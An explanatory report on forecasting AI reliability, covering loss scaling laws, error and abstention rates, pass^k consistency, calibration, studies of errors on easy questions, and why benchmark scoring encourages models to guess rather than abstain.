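# Forecasting the reliability of AI systems: error rates, abstention and consistency as models scale

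## How scaling forecasts work, and what accuracy leaves out

Forecasters usually estimate how well future AI systems will perform by measuring existing ones and extending the trend. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers then train them further to answer questions, write code or work as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Forecasters have mostly extended trends in models' prediction error on text, their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), or their time horizons (the length of task a model can complete half the time).

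Besides accuracy, a company that wants an agent to issue refunds unattended needs to know whether the agent does the same thing when the same request comes twice, whether it stops when it lacks the information, and how bad its mistakes are. Reliability covers all of this, and it is much less clear that anyone can forecast it. This section starts with the kind of forecast that does work.

### The scaling law for loss

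Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then post-train it to be useful, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. The standard measure of pretraining is loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) illustrates the calculation with the probability a model assigns to "chocolate" after "I really like". The loss, called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each correct token in a test text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

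Loss falls with model size along a regular curve, which researchers write as

L(N) = E + A·N^(−a)

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and E is the loss that remains however large the model gets, because text is never fully predictable. A and a are constants. Moving E to the left and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − a·log N, which is a straight line in log N. The forecaster trains several small models, fits E, A and a to their losses, and uses the curve to predict the loss of a model too expensive to train without a forecast. The same method works with the amount of data or computing power in place of N.

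If E is 1.7 and a is 0.3, each tenfold increase in size halves the part of the loss above E. With these invented values, if a model with a billion parameters has a loss of 2.5, one ten times larger should reach 2.1. The next two tenfold increases should bring the loss to 1.9 and then 1.8, with each improvement half the size of the previous one.

Quantities other than loss can also follow a power law. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured how often the correct token ranks among a model's top k guesses. Across 24 models spanning more than five orders of magnitude in size, the negative logarithm of that frequency followed a power law about as closely as loss does, for k from 1 to roughly 100. The law broke down when they set k to 20,000 or 30,000, which is close to the whole vocabulary of some models. A measure can therefore follow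 a power law under one definition but not under a similar one, which is a reason to check each reliability measure separately.

### From loss to a benchmark score

Forecasters need a further step to get from a model's predicted loss to what the model will be able to do. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compares two ways of forecasting benchmark scores. One-step methods predict a score directly from computing power or release date. Two-step methods first predict an intermediate quantity, such as a model's general standing across many benchmarks, and then convert it into the score. The paper tests both by backtesting, which involves hiding the later results, forecasting them from the earlier ones, and comparing the forecasts with the actual results.

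The conversion is where regularity tends to get lost. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the loss of it stage by stage, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question they measured how closely the score tracked training compute:

1. They began with the log-probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions showed a correlation with compute above 0.75.
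2. They then counted only the answers on offer and rescaled those probabilities to sum to one. The share of questions above 0.75 dropped to about 40%.
3. Finally they marked the model right if the correct answer had the highest probability and wrong otherwise. This is accuracy, and it tracked compute less well again.

At the second stage, the wrong answers make the forecast less reliable. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the correct option has doubled, so the loss on it has improved, but the larger model now gets the question wrong. A forecast of accuracy therefore also has to predict how probability moves among the wrong options, which the scaling law for loss does not predict.

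An earlier paper led by Schaeffer, from 2023, argued that the choice of metric caused many of the sudden jumps in benchmark scores as models grew, which implied that smooth metrics would fix the problem. In the 2024 work, however, switching to the Brier score, a smooth metric, did not recover the lost predictability. The Brier score sums the squared gaps between the probabilities assigned to the options and the truth (one for the correct option, zero for the rest). These results are old and come from models of at most 13 billion parameters, but the mechanism is arithmetic and does not depend on the models being small.

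A second kind of distortion arises when a task needs many correct steps in a row. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets all N of them right with probability p^N. A run of 20 tokens succeeds 12% of the time at p = 0.9 and 82% at p = 0.99. Yue and colleagues used this to explain how a smooth trend can produce abrupt gains in ability. Their explanation includes models that always pick their top-ranked token, a case they say the earlier explanation from loss did not cover. The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which also matters for repeated runs.

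Schaeffer and colleagues cite evidence that scores pooled over dozens of benchmarks follow clearer trends than scores on single tasks. These trends can help forecast a model's average performance, but they don't help much in predicting which tasks it will fail.

### Time trends and OpenAI's loss record

A scaling law relates a measure to something the developer controls, such as model size. A time trend relates it to the release date, so it includes the effects of everything that changed between releases, such as better data, better training recipes and any growth in spending. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the public training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12.0 times more compute-efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more compute-efficient.

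The current example is the loss record that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure for AI developers. The record covers 13 base models (models that have only been pretrained), tested on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Recent models are below 0.8. A fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability on the correct token rose from about 37% to about 47%. The model at 0.76 was the one that OpenAI says began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

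*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight segments to pretraining loss against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Someone who extended the first segment at the end of 2025 would have expected a further drop of 0.1 to take four and a half years, but at the new rate it takes less than eight months.

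The scaling law by itself does not produce a bend like this. If model size grows by the same factor each year, the yearly drops get smaller, as they did in the invented example. Something else must have changed, and people disagree about what. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, and calls this the null hypothesis to beat. Others suspect the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that the figures do not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. It also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though the post expresses doubt about this. OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. Raschka would like to see a plot of loss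 against training compute, which would help settle the matter, but OpenAI's chart uses dates instead. Without compute, the record is a time trend with a break in it, and extending the steeper segment assumes that whatever caused the break will continue.

Loss also does not capture what happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply on behalf of the rival developer Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to figures from that reply, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed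 Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Among models whose parameters anyone can download, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that capability at a constant loss still rises about half as fast as it does at the frontier of such models.

Loss can also depart from its trend while measures of capability stay on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers noted this pattern in OpenAI's models on 5 December 2026, based on two capability indices. They tentatively suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

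If loss and average capability can diverge this much, there is little reason to expect either to predict consistency or abstention. Forecasting those requires collecting data on each and fitting it separately.

### Measures that accuracy hides

Accuracy is the share of questions or tasks in a test set that a system gets right, and the error rate is the share it answers wrongly. The two add up to 100% only if the system always answers. For example, two systems might each get 60 out of 100 questions right, for an accuracy of 60%. The first answers the other 40 wrongly, so its error rate is 40%. The second answers 10 wrongly and says it does not know on 30, so its error rate is 10% and its abstention rate is 30%. The hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined, is 100% for the first system and 25% for the second.

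Consistency is how far a system gives the same outcome when it repeats the same task. Two formulas do most of the work. If a system succeeds on a given task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and

pass^k = p^k

is the chance that all k succeed. For a whole test set, compute the value for each task and average.

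Consider two agents, each with 90% accuracy. Agent A succeeds on each task with probability 0.9. Agent B always solves the same 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 99.999999% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

Agent A is more useful when the operator can reliably recognise a success, because the operator can rerun it until it succeeds. Without that ability, an operator who gives Agent A the same job eight times is more likely than not to get at least one failure. Agent B is predictable once the operator has learned which jobs it cannot do. Any system with 90% accuracy and independent runs has a pass^8 between 43% (Agent A) and 90% (Agent B), and accuracy alone doesn't determine where in that range it falls.

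Raising the observed success rate to the power k overstates pass^k on average, because lucky samples raise the estimate by more than unlucky ones lower it. If a model succeeds in c of n runs of a task, with n at least k, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For pass@k, it is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

The remaining two measures concern the confidence a system reports in its answers. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches actual success. If a system is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A common way to summarize calibration is to sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers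 from wrong ones. It is usually measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

A system can have good calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. For example, two systems might each be right 90% of the time. If the first reports 90% confidence on every answer, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help a person decide which answers to check. If the second reports 60% on every right answer and 50% on every wrong one, it is badly calibrated, with an average gap of 41 points, but checking every answer below 55% would catch all its mistakes.

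### Linear, log-error and log-odds axes

After picking a measure, the forecaster also has to pick an axis, and for high success rates this choice can matter more than the data. Going from 90% to 99% is a gain of nine points on a linear axis, but it also cuts errors tenfold, from one in ten to one in a hundred. Engineers count such success rates in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. For a success rate p, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − p), so an axis in nines shows the error rate on a log scale. The steps from 90% to 99% and from 99% to 99.9% are the same length on this axis, but on a linear axis the second is a tenth the size of the first.

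A log-odds axis plots log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. It treats accuracies near 0% and near 100% symmetrically, and near 100% it is almost the same as the log-error axis. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) in effect uses this axis for an index of mathematical ability, because the index is based on a model in which the log-odds of a correct answer rise in proportion to the gap between a system's ability and a question's difficulty.

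A trend that is straight on a linear accuracy axis is curved on a log-error axis, and vice versa. If accuracy rises by a fixed number of points each year, the error rate falls by the same number, which is a growing fraction of the errors that remain. The line on a log-error axis therefore bends downwards, more and more steeply as errors approach zero. If errors instead halve every year, the log-error line is straight, while accuracy on a linear axis rises quickly at first and then levels off as it approaches 100%.

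Suppose a system went from 80% to 90% over the past year. Two points fit a straight line on any axis, and the forecasts are these:

| Straight line on | After one more year | Time to 99% | Time to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear axis | 100% | 0.9 years | 1.0 years |
| Log-error axis | 95% | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Log-odds axis | 95.3% | 3.0 years | 5.8 years |

The linear forecast reaches an impossible 110% within two years. The other two are reasonable but may be too hopeful, because a straight line in nines implies that errors can fall all the way to zero. Errors may have a floor, like the E in the formula for loss. If 1% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a system that is always right will score only 99%, or two nines.

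More data can help choose between curves. Epoch AI fitted eight, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of capability. It judged each curve by how well it predicted later results from earlier ones, mainly over the following six months. On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before answering) and for older models did best. Several faster-growing curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Choosing between curves is even harder when success rates are near the top of the scale. In the table, the log-error and log-odds forecasts differ by 0.3 points after a year, on a benchmark of 500 tasks where the sampling error alone is about one point, but their dates for reaching 99.9% are ten months apart.

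## Errors on easy questions as models grow

People who give work to an AI model tend to assume that if it can do the hard cases, it can do the easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2024), the largest test of that assumption, covered 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023. Its data do not show that bigger models make more mistakes on easy questions, although the title is easy to read that way.

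### A test of 32 models from 2020 to 2023

Ten of the models were OpenAI's, ranging from the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, to two versions of GPT-4. Ten were Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The other twelve came from BLOOM, an open scientific project, with 0.56 to 176 billion parameters. Some were raw (only pretrained), and the rest were post-trained to follow instructions. The LLaMA and BLOOM families include nine pairs with the same pretraining, one raw and one post-trained, which helps separate the effects of size and post-training.

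The questions covered five domains:

| Domain | Task | Questions | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a set distance of another | 2,341 | Obscurity of the city |
| Science | Multiple choice, from basic to graduate level | About 1,540 | Human ratings |
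| Transforms | Reformat or edit a piece of text | 730 | Length of text and amount of change |

Zhou and colleagues put these measures on one scale by surveying people about how hard the questions looked. A question's score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of people the participants expected to get it wrong. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35. Most participants were not experts, so ratings are high in some domains. For example, naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scores 92.

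Each model received every question in 15 wordings, taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams and the web. A program then sorted the roughly 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, admissions of ignorance and text that didn't answer the question, so a small raw model that rambled counted as avoiding the question.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

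The share of correct answers rose as models grew and as developers post-trained them. It fell as questions got harder for people in every domain and model family, except for BLOOM on addition, where the correlation was weak. Human difficulty ratings are therefore a fair guide to where a model is more likely to fail.

Wrong answers also became more common, because models stopped avoiding questions faster than they learned to answer them. In OpenAI's series, avoidance dropped sharply between the smallest GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, a post-trained model from 2022, and wrong answers replaced much of it. Avoidance rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost vanished in GPT-4.

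Suppose a model goes from 30% correct, 60% avoidant and 10% wrong to 60% correct, 5% avoidant and 35% wrong. Its accuracy has doubled, but its error rate has more than tripled. Its hallucination rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of wrong and avoidant answers combined, has risen from 14% to 88%. A forecaster who tracked only accuracy would miss both increases.

Zhou and colleagues found that the same hallucination rate, which they call ultracrepidarianism, rose strongly with training compute among the models whose compute they knew. Wrong answers as a share of all answers also rose considerably with compute among raw models. Among post-trained models, this share was higher to begin with, and extra compute did not reduce it.

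Avoidance would still be useful if models saved it for questions they were likely to get wrong, but in most cases it had little or no link to difficulty. The way models avoided questions improved somewhat, as post-trained models admitted ignorance more often and rambled less often. Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers caused the overall decline in avoidance by penalising hedged answers. There is separate evidence on abstention in later models, so the decline up to 2023 should not be assumed to apply to them.

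Wording mattered less as models improved. The study's measure of prompting stability starts from a question and a wording that a model got right, and asks how often it also gets the question right in another wording. It averages this with the same figure for answers that were not right, then rescales the result to run from 0 to 100. Post-trained models were more stable than raw ones, though pockets of instability remained at every level of difficulty. Some wordings produced fewer errors on hard questions and more on easy ones, which is awkward for a user who picks a wording by trying it on hard cases. (All of this concerns changes of wording. Repeating an identical request is a different test, and the study set its models to pick the most probable token each time.)

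A second survey tested whether people could catch the errors. Participants saw questions with a model's answers and marked each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake, accepting a wrong answer as correct, was rare enough to leave a safe operating region only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. People recognised when questions were hard but still often accepted wrong answers to them. Futurism reported that participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of answers overall.

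### Whether easy errors rise or merely persist

The study supports the claim that no range of difficulty became free of error as models grew, which is different from claiming that errors on easy questions rose. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct on the easiest questions, after allowing for guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mostly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy questions. It came closest to an error-free range in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

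Zhou and colleagues report no fall in accuracy on easy questions as models grow. They describe improvement on hard questions while problems with easy ones persist. The error rate can still rise without a fall in accuracy if a model starts giving wrong answers where it used to give rambling non-answers.

Difficulty discordance is the study's term for the underlying problem. A model with perfect difficulty concordance gets every question right up to some level of difficulty and every harder one wrong. If two models each get six of ten questions right, but one gets the six easiest and the other gets six scattered across the range of difficulty, only the first model's user knows at what difficulty to stop trusting it. Concordance can also fall without any answers getting worse. A model that learns to answer some very hard questions but keeps its old mistakes on easy ones becomes more accurate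 and less concordant. On the study's measure, the correct answers of post-trained models were less concordant with human difficulty than those of raw models.

These models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models and models with tools. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples from four stronger models, including o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The o1-preview model unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The smaller o1-mini spent 103 seconds on one very hard task and then gave a wrong answer. These anecdotes show that the stronger models still made errors on easy tasks, but not how common those errors were.

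### How faulty questions hide genuine errors

Counting rare errors takes a benchmark whose own errors are rarer still. Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 questions and that the answer key is wrong for 20 of them, a label-error rate of 2%. A model scores 98%. One explanation is that it answered everything correctly and lost marks only where the key was wrong. But a model can also match a wrong key, because it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote it or because the benchmark was in its training data. All of these models score 98%:

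| Wrong keys the model matches | Genuine errors on the 980 sound questions | True error rate on sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 of 20 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 20 of 20 | 20 | 2.0% |

The score is therefore compatible with any true error rate from zero to about 2%, or zero to about 20,000 failures per million similar requests. Even when models match none of the wrong keys, those keys make large differences in error rate look small. For example, true error rates of 0.1% and 1% would produce scores of 97.9% and 97.0%.

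Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tried to remove this noise from fifteen older benchmarks, most of which had fallen out of use because models scored so well on them. They gave samples of the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys and discarded questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed. One discarded question asked whether a baby was wearing socks when the picture gave no way to tell. They discarded 662 of the 3,662 questions, and more than half of those came from a benchmark about images. They call the remaining 3,000 questions platinum benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. Some faulty questions may survive, since nobody inspected the text questions on which every model agreed with the key.

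How much of the apparent error disappeared depended on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning | Share due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Subtracting the share of faulty questions from a model's measured error rate doesn't reliably give its true error rate. Vendrow and colleagues discarded 26 of 300 questions sampled from GSM8K and corrected the answer key for one, so 9% were faulty. But the average model's measured error rate before cleaning was only 3.4%, so subtracting would give a negative error rate. Models had evidently given the expected answer to most of the faulty questions.

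The errors that remained after cleaning are hard to excuse. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out badly because "it got full of ink". Asked what "it" is, most of the models chose the pen instead of the coffee.

Within each family, though, the more capable model made fewer of these errors. The figures below are error rates averaged over five categories of text benchmark:

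| Family | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (Small, Large) | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 (Flash, Pro) | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o (mini, August 2024 version) | 6.9% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion, 405 billion parameters) | 4.0% | 1.9% |

Error rates fell by 40% to 68% from the weaker model to the stronger. This is fairly direct evidence against the claim that errors on easy questions rise with scale. It also fits poorly with Vendrow and colleagues' remark that further scaling does not seem to address the gap between capability and reliability. The best model, o1 on its high reasoning setting, made 13 errors on the 2,752 text questions.

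Progress was uneven across tasks. The newer o3-mini was close to o1 in mathematics but got 35 of 164 questions wrong on one reading benchmark, compared with 5 for o1.

Some models may make no errors on the easiest questions. On the three simplest mathematics benchmarks, o1, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors in 421 questions. But a model that fails on average once in 200 questions would answer all 421 correctly about one time in eight, so these scores can't establish even 99.9% reliability.

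### Where the remaining errors fall

The remaining errors are often systematic. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events in a passage happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a quotient that was already a whole number, and it did so about 20% of the time when the right answer was prime.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found the same clustering with far more data in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). They turned grade-school problems into templates and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. On a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model run on a low reasoning setting, came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On another template, two models had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a 2.4-fold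 difference that a benchmark of a few hundred questions would almost certainly miss. These rates are for a majority vote over 16 runs, which filters out random slips and leaves the mistakes a model makes repeatedly.

Because errors cluster on certain inputs, an average error rate is a poor guide for any particular deployment. A business will see almost no failures if its requests never involve those inputs, and many more than the benchmark suggested if they often do.

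A different approach is to check every problem, starting from the smallest, until the model fails. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, defines the zero-error horizon as the largest size up to which a model solves every instance of a problem when the prompt is fixed and the model always chooses the most probable token. In January 2026, GPT-5.2's horizon for multiplication without tools was 126. It correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. Its horizon was four characters for deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones, and it failed on 11000. It also accepted an unbalanced string of eleven parentheses as balanced.

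A calculator would fix the multiplication errors if the model used it. Sato also reports that the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering often misjudged a string of parentheses. These tests show that an error-free range can exist on a narrow task, which qualifies the more pessimistic reading of the 2024 study, but that range may be much smaller than a user would expect.

### Ambiguity as a ceiling on reliability

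Some questions have no single right answer given what the prompt contains, and a larger model cannot supply what is missing. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes this into a theorem. Let X be the prompt and Y the output that would count as right. Let C be context that affects Y but is missing from X, such as which of two towns with the same name the user has in mind. The entropy H(Y) measures in bits how uncertain the right output is before anyone sees the prompt, and H(Y|X) measures how uncertain it remains afterwards. The difference between them is the mutual information I(X;Y), and the reliability ceiling is

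R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

which is the share of the uncertainty that the prompt removes.

A model receives the prompt X but not C, so its output depends only on X and random sampling. By the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The output therefore cannot contain more information about Y than X does, whatever the model's size or design.

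For example, suppose eight outputs are equally likely to be right, so that H(Y) is 3 bits, and the prompt narrows them to two, which leaves 1 bit. The ceiling, R*, is then 2/3. The best any model can do is pick one of the two and be right half the time, so R* is not a limit on accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, a model that always gave the opposite of the right answer would have an accuracy of zero, even though its answers would carry full information about the right ones.

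Majumdar divides the shortfall, 1 − R*, into a resolvable part, which better context could remove, and a subjective part, which nothing could remove. Arithmetic and formal proofs have no shortfall. The shortfall is resolvable for factual questions and medical diagnosis, because a document or another test could settle the answer, and subjective for creative writing.

The argument rests on several assumptions:

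- Each task has a fixed probability distribution over prompts, missing context and right outputs.
- Nothing about the missing context reaches the model except through the prompt.
- The prompt and the full context together determine the right output. The division into resolvable and subjective parts needs this, and it is hard to accept for a poem.
- Outputs that do the same job count as the same output. Many different programs can meet one specification, so a word-for-word comparison would put the ceiling for coding below 1 when any working program would do.

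As evidence, Majumdar compares the top scores on published benchmarks with how close the leading models' scores are to each other. On most writing benchmarks, the leaders have similar scores well below the maximum, while on every mathematics benchmark where the leaders have similar scores, the top score is nearly perfect. Some benchmarks of factual questions show the first pattern and others the second. These results fit the theory, but faulty answer keys would also keep the leading models' scores close together below 100%, and the SVAMP figures show how large that effect can be.

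The ceiling is 1 for most of the easy questions discussed here, because the prompt determines the answer. Cleaning a benchmark amounts to discarding questions with a lower ceiling. Majumdar's argument can explain why some scores level off below 100%, but not why a model gets 127 × 82 wrong.

### Predicting easy errors from scale

No published formula appears to predict a model's error rate on easy questions from its size, data or compute. Zhou and colleagues plotted avoidance and wrong answers against compute but did not fit a law to the easy questions. Vendrow and colleagues compared models by name, and the sizes of many of those models are unpublished. Majumdar derives a scaling law in which performance is limited by model size or training data, whichever is scarcer, but the law predicts loss rather than error rates.

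The best raw material for a fit comes from Sato, who tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on all 9,801 products of numbers from 1 to 99:

| Parameters | Errors | Accuracy | Horizon, main prompt | Horizon, average of five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 4,412 | 55.0% | 0 | 3.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 2,360 | 75.9% | 20 | 15.2 |
| 3 billion | 2,032 | 79.3% | 15 | 12.0 |
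| 7 billion | 668 | 93.2% | 22 | 21.8 |
| 14 billion | 287 | 97.1% | 26 | 36.4 |
| 32 billion | 140 | 98.6% | 33 | 35.6 |
| 72 billion | 141 | 98.6% | 42 | 42.0 |

The horizon generally grows with model size, but not always. It shrank between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters even though accuracy rose, so the larger model got at least one easy question, a small product, wrong that the smaller model got right. Between 32 and 72 billion parameters, the horizon grew from 33 to 42 while accuracy did not change.

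Sato attributes the uneven growth to a shift from memorising products to calculating them. Memorised products have gaps in random places, and one gap among the small numbers is enough to cut the horizon short. In larger models, success depended less on how often a product appeared in a large sample of web text, and more of the errors looked like slips in long multiplication. The horizon also varies with the prompt, from 26 to 43 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Because one mistake can cut the horizon from 100 to 9, it is sensitive to isolated errors but difficult to extrapolate.

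The error counts fall at every step up to 32 billion parameters, but a power law fitted to those six models predicts about 80 errors for the 72-billion-parameter model, which made 141. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.7, though the model is just over twice the size of the largest one in the fit. The miss is easy to overlook when the results are given as accuracy, because the forecast was 99.2% and the result was 98.6%.

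## Abstention and wrong answers on factual questions

OpenAI's SimpleQA test consists of short factual questions, each with one right answer. A grader marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's smaller reasoning models on it:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | 26% | 75% |
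| Abstention rate | 52% | 1% |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |
| Accuracy on the questions it attempted | 46% | 24% |

The last two rows are calculated from the first three. The table's "error rate" is what OpenAI calls the "rate of hallucination". In every hundred questions, the older model, o4-mini, attempted 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini. It got two more right and 49 more wrong, giving 2.9 times as many wrong answers overall. gpt-5-thinking-mini is therefore the better choice for anyone who loses at least a twentieth as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, even though it ranks second by accuracy.

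### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, attributes hallucinations to the way benchmarks award points. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even for a random guess at someone's birthday, which is right about one time in 365.

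Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains false statements. On this argument, training models to do well on such tests produces models that guess.

Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, for some t between 0 and 1. Answering then beats abstaining when

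p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p − pt > t − pt, so p > t. The model should answer only when its confidence is above t.

With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% confident gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70% confidence it loses 0.2 points on average, and at 75% it breaks even. Ordinary accuracy is the case t = 0, where there is no penalty for a wrong answer.

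Some earlier tests penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to do the same, and to state in the instructions the confidence threshold t above which a model should answer. Without a stated penalty, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does are each best for some users, so no ranking can be right for everyone. With a stated penalty, a tester can run the same questions at several values of t and check whether the model answers fewer of them, and gets a larger share of those right, as t rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration.

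At t = 0.5, where a wrong answer loses one point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred SimpleQA questions and o4-mini would score −51. Abstaining on every question would score zero, so even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, answered too often for a user who penalizes errors this much.

The argument establishes what a model should do to maximise its score, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules to measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmark scoring.

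### False answers from pretraining

Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation of where false answers come from in the first place. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every plausible statement, so it can double as a classifier: count a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

err ≥ 2·err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_c is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is tiny because 364 dates are wrong. δ should be small after pretraining, because if the model put too much or too little total probability on the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, and training would already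 have moved in that direction.

A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones. For facts without any pattern, a developer could estimate the minimum error rate by counting the share of such facts in the training data that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method of using the share of observations seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen.

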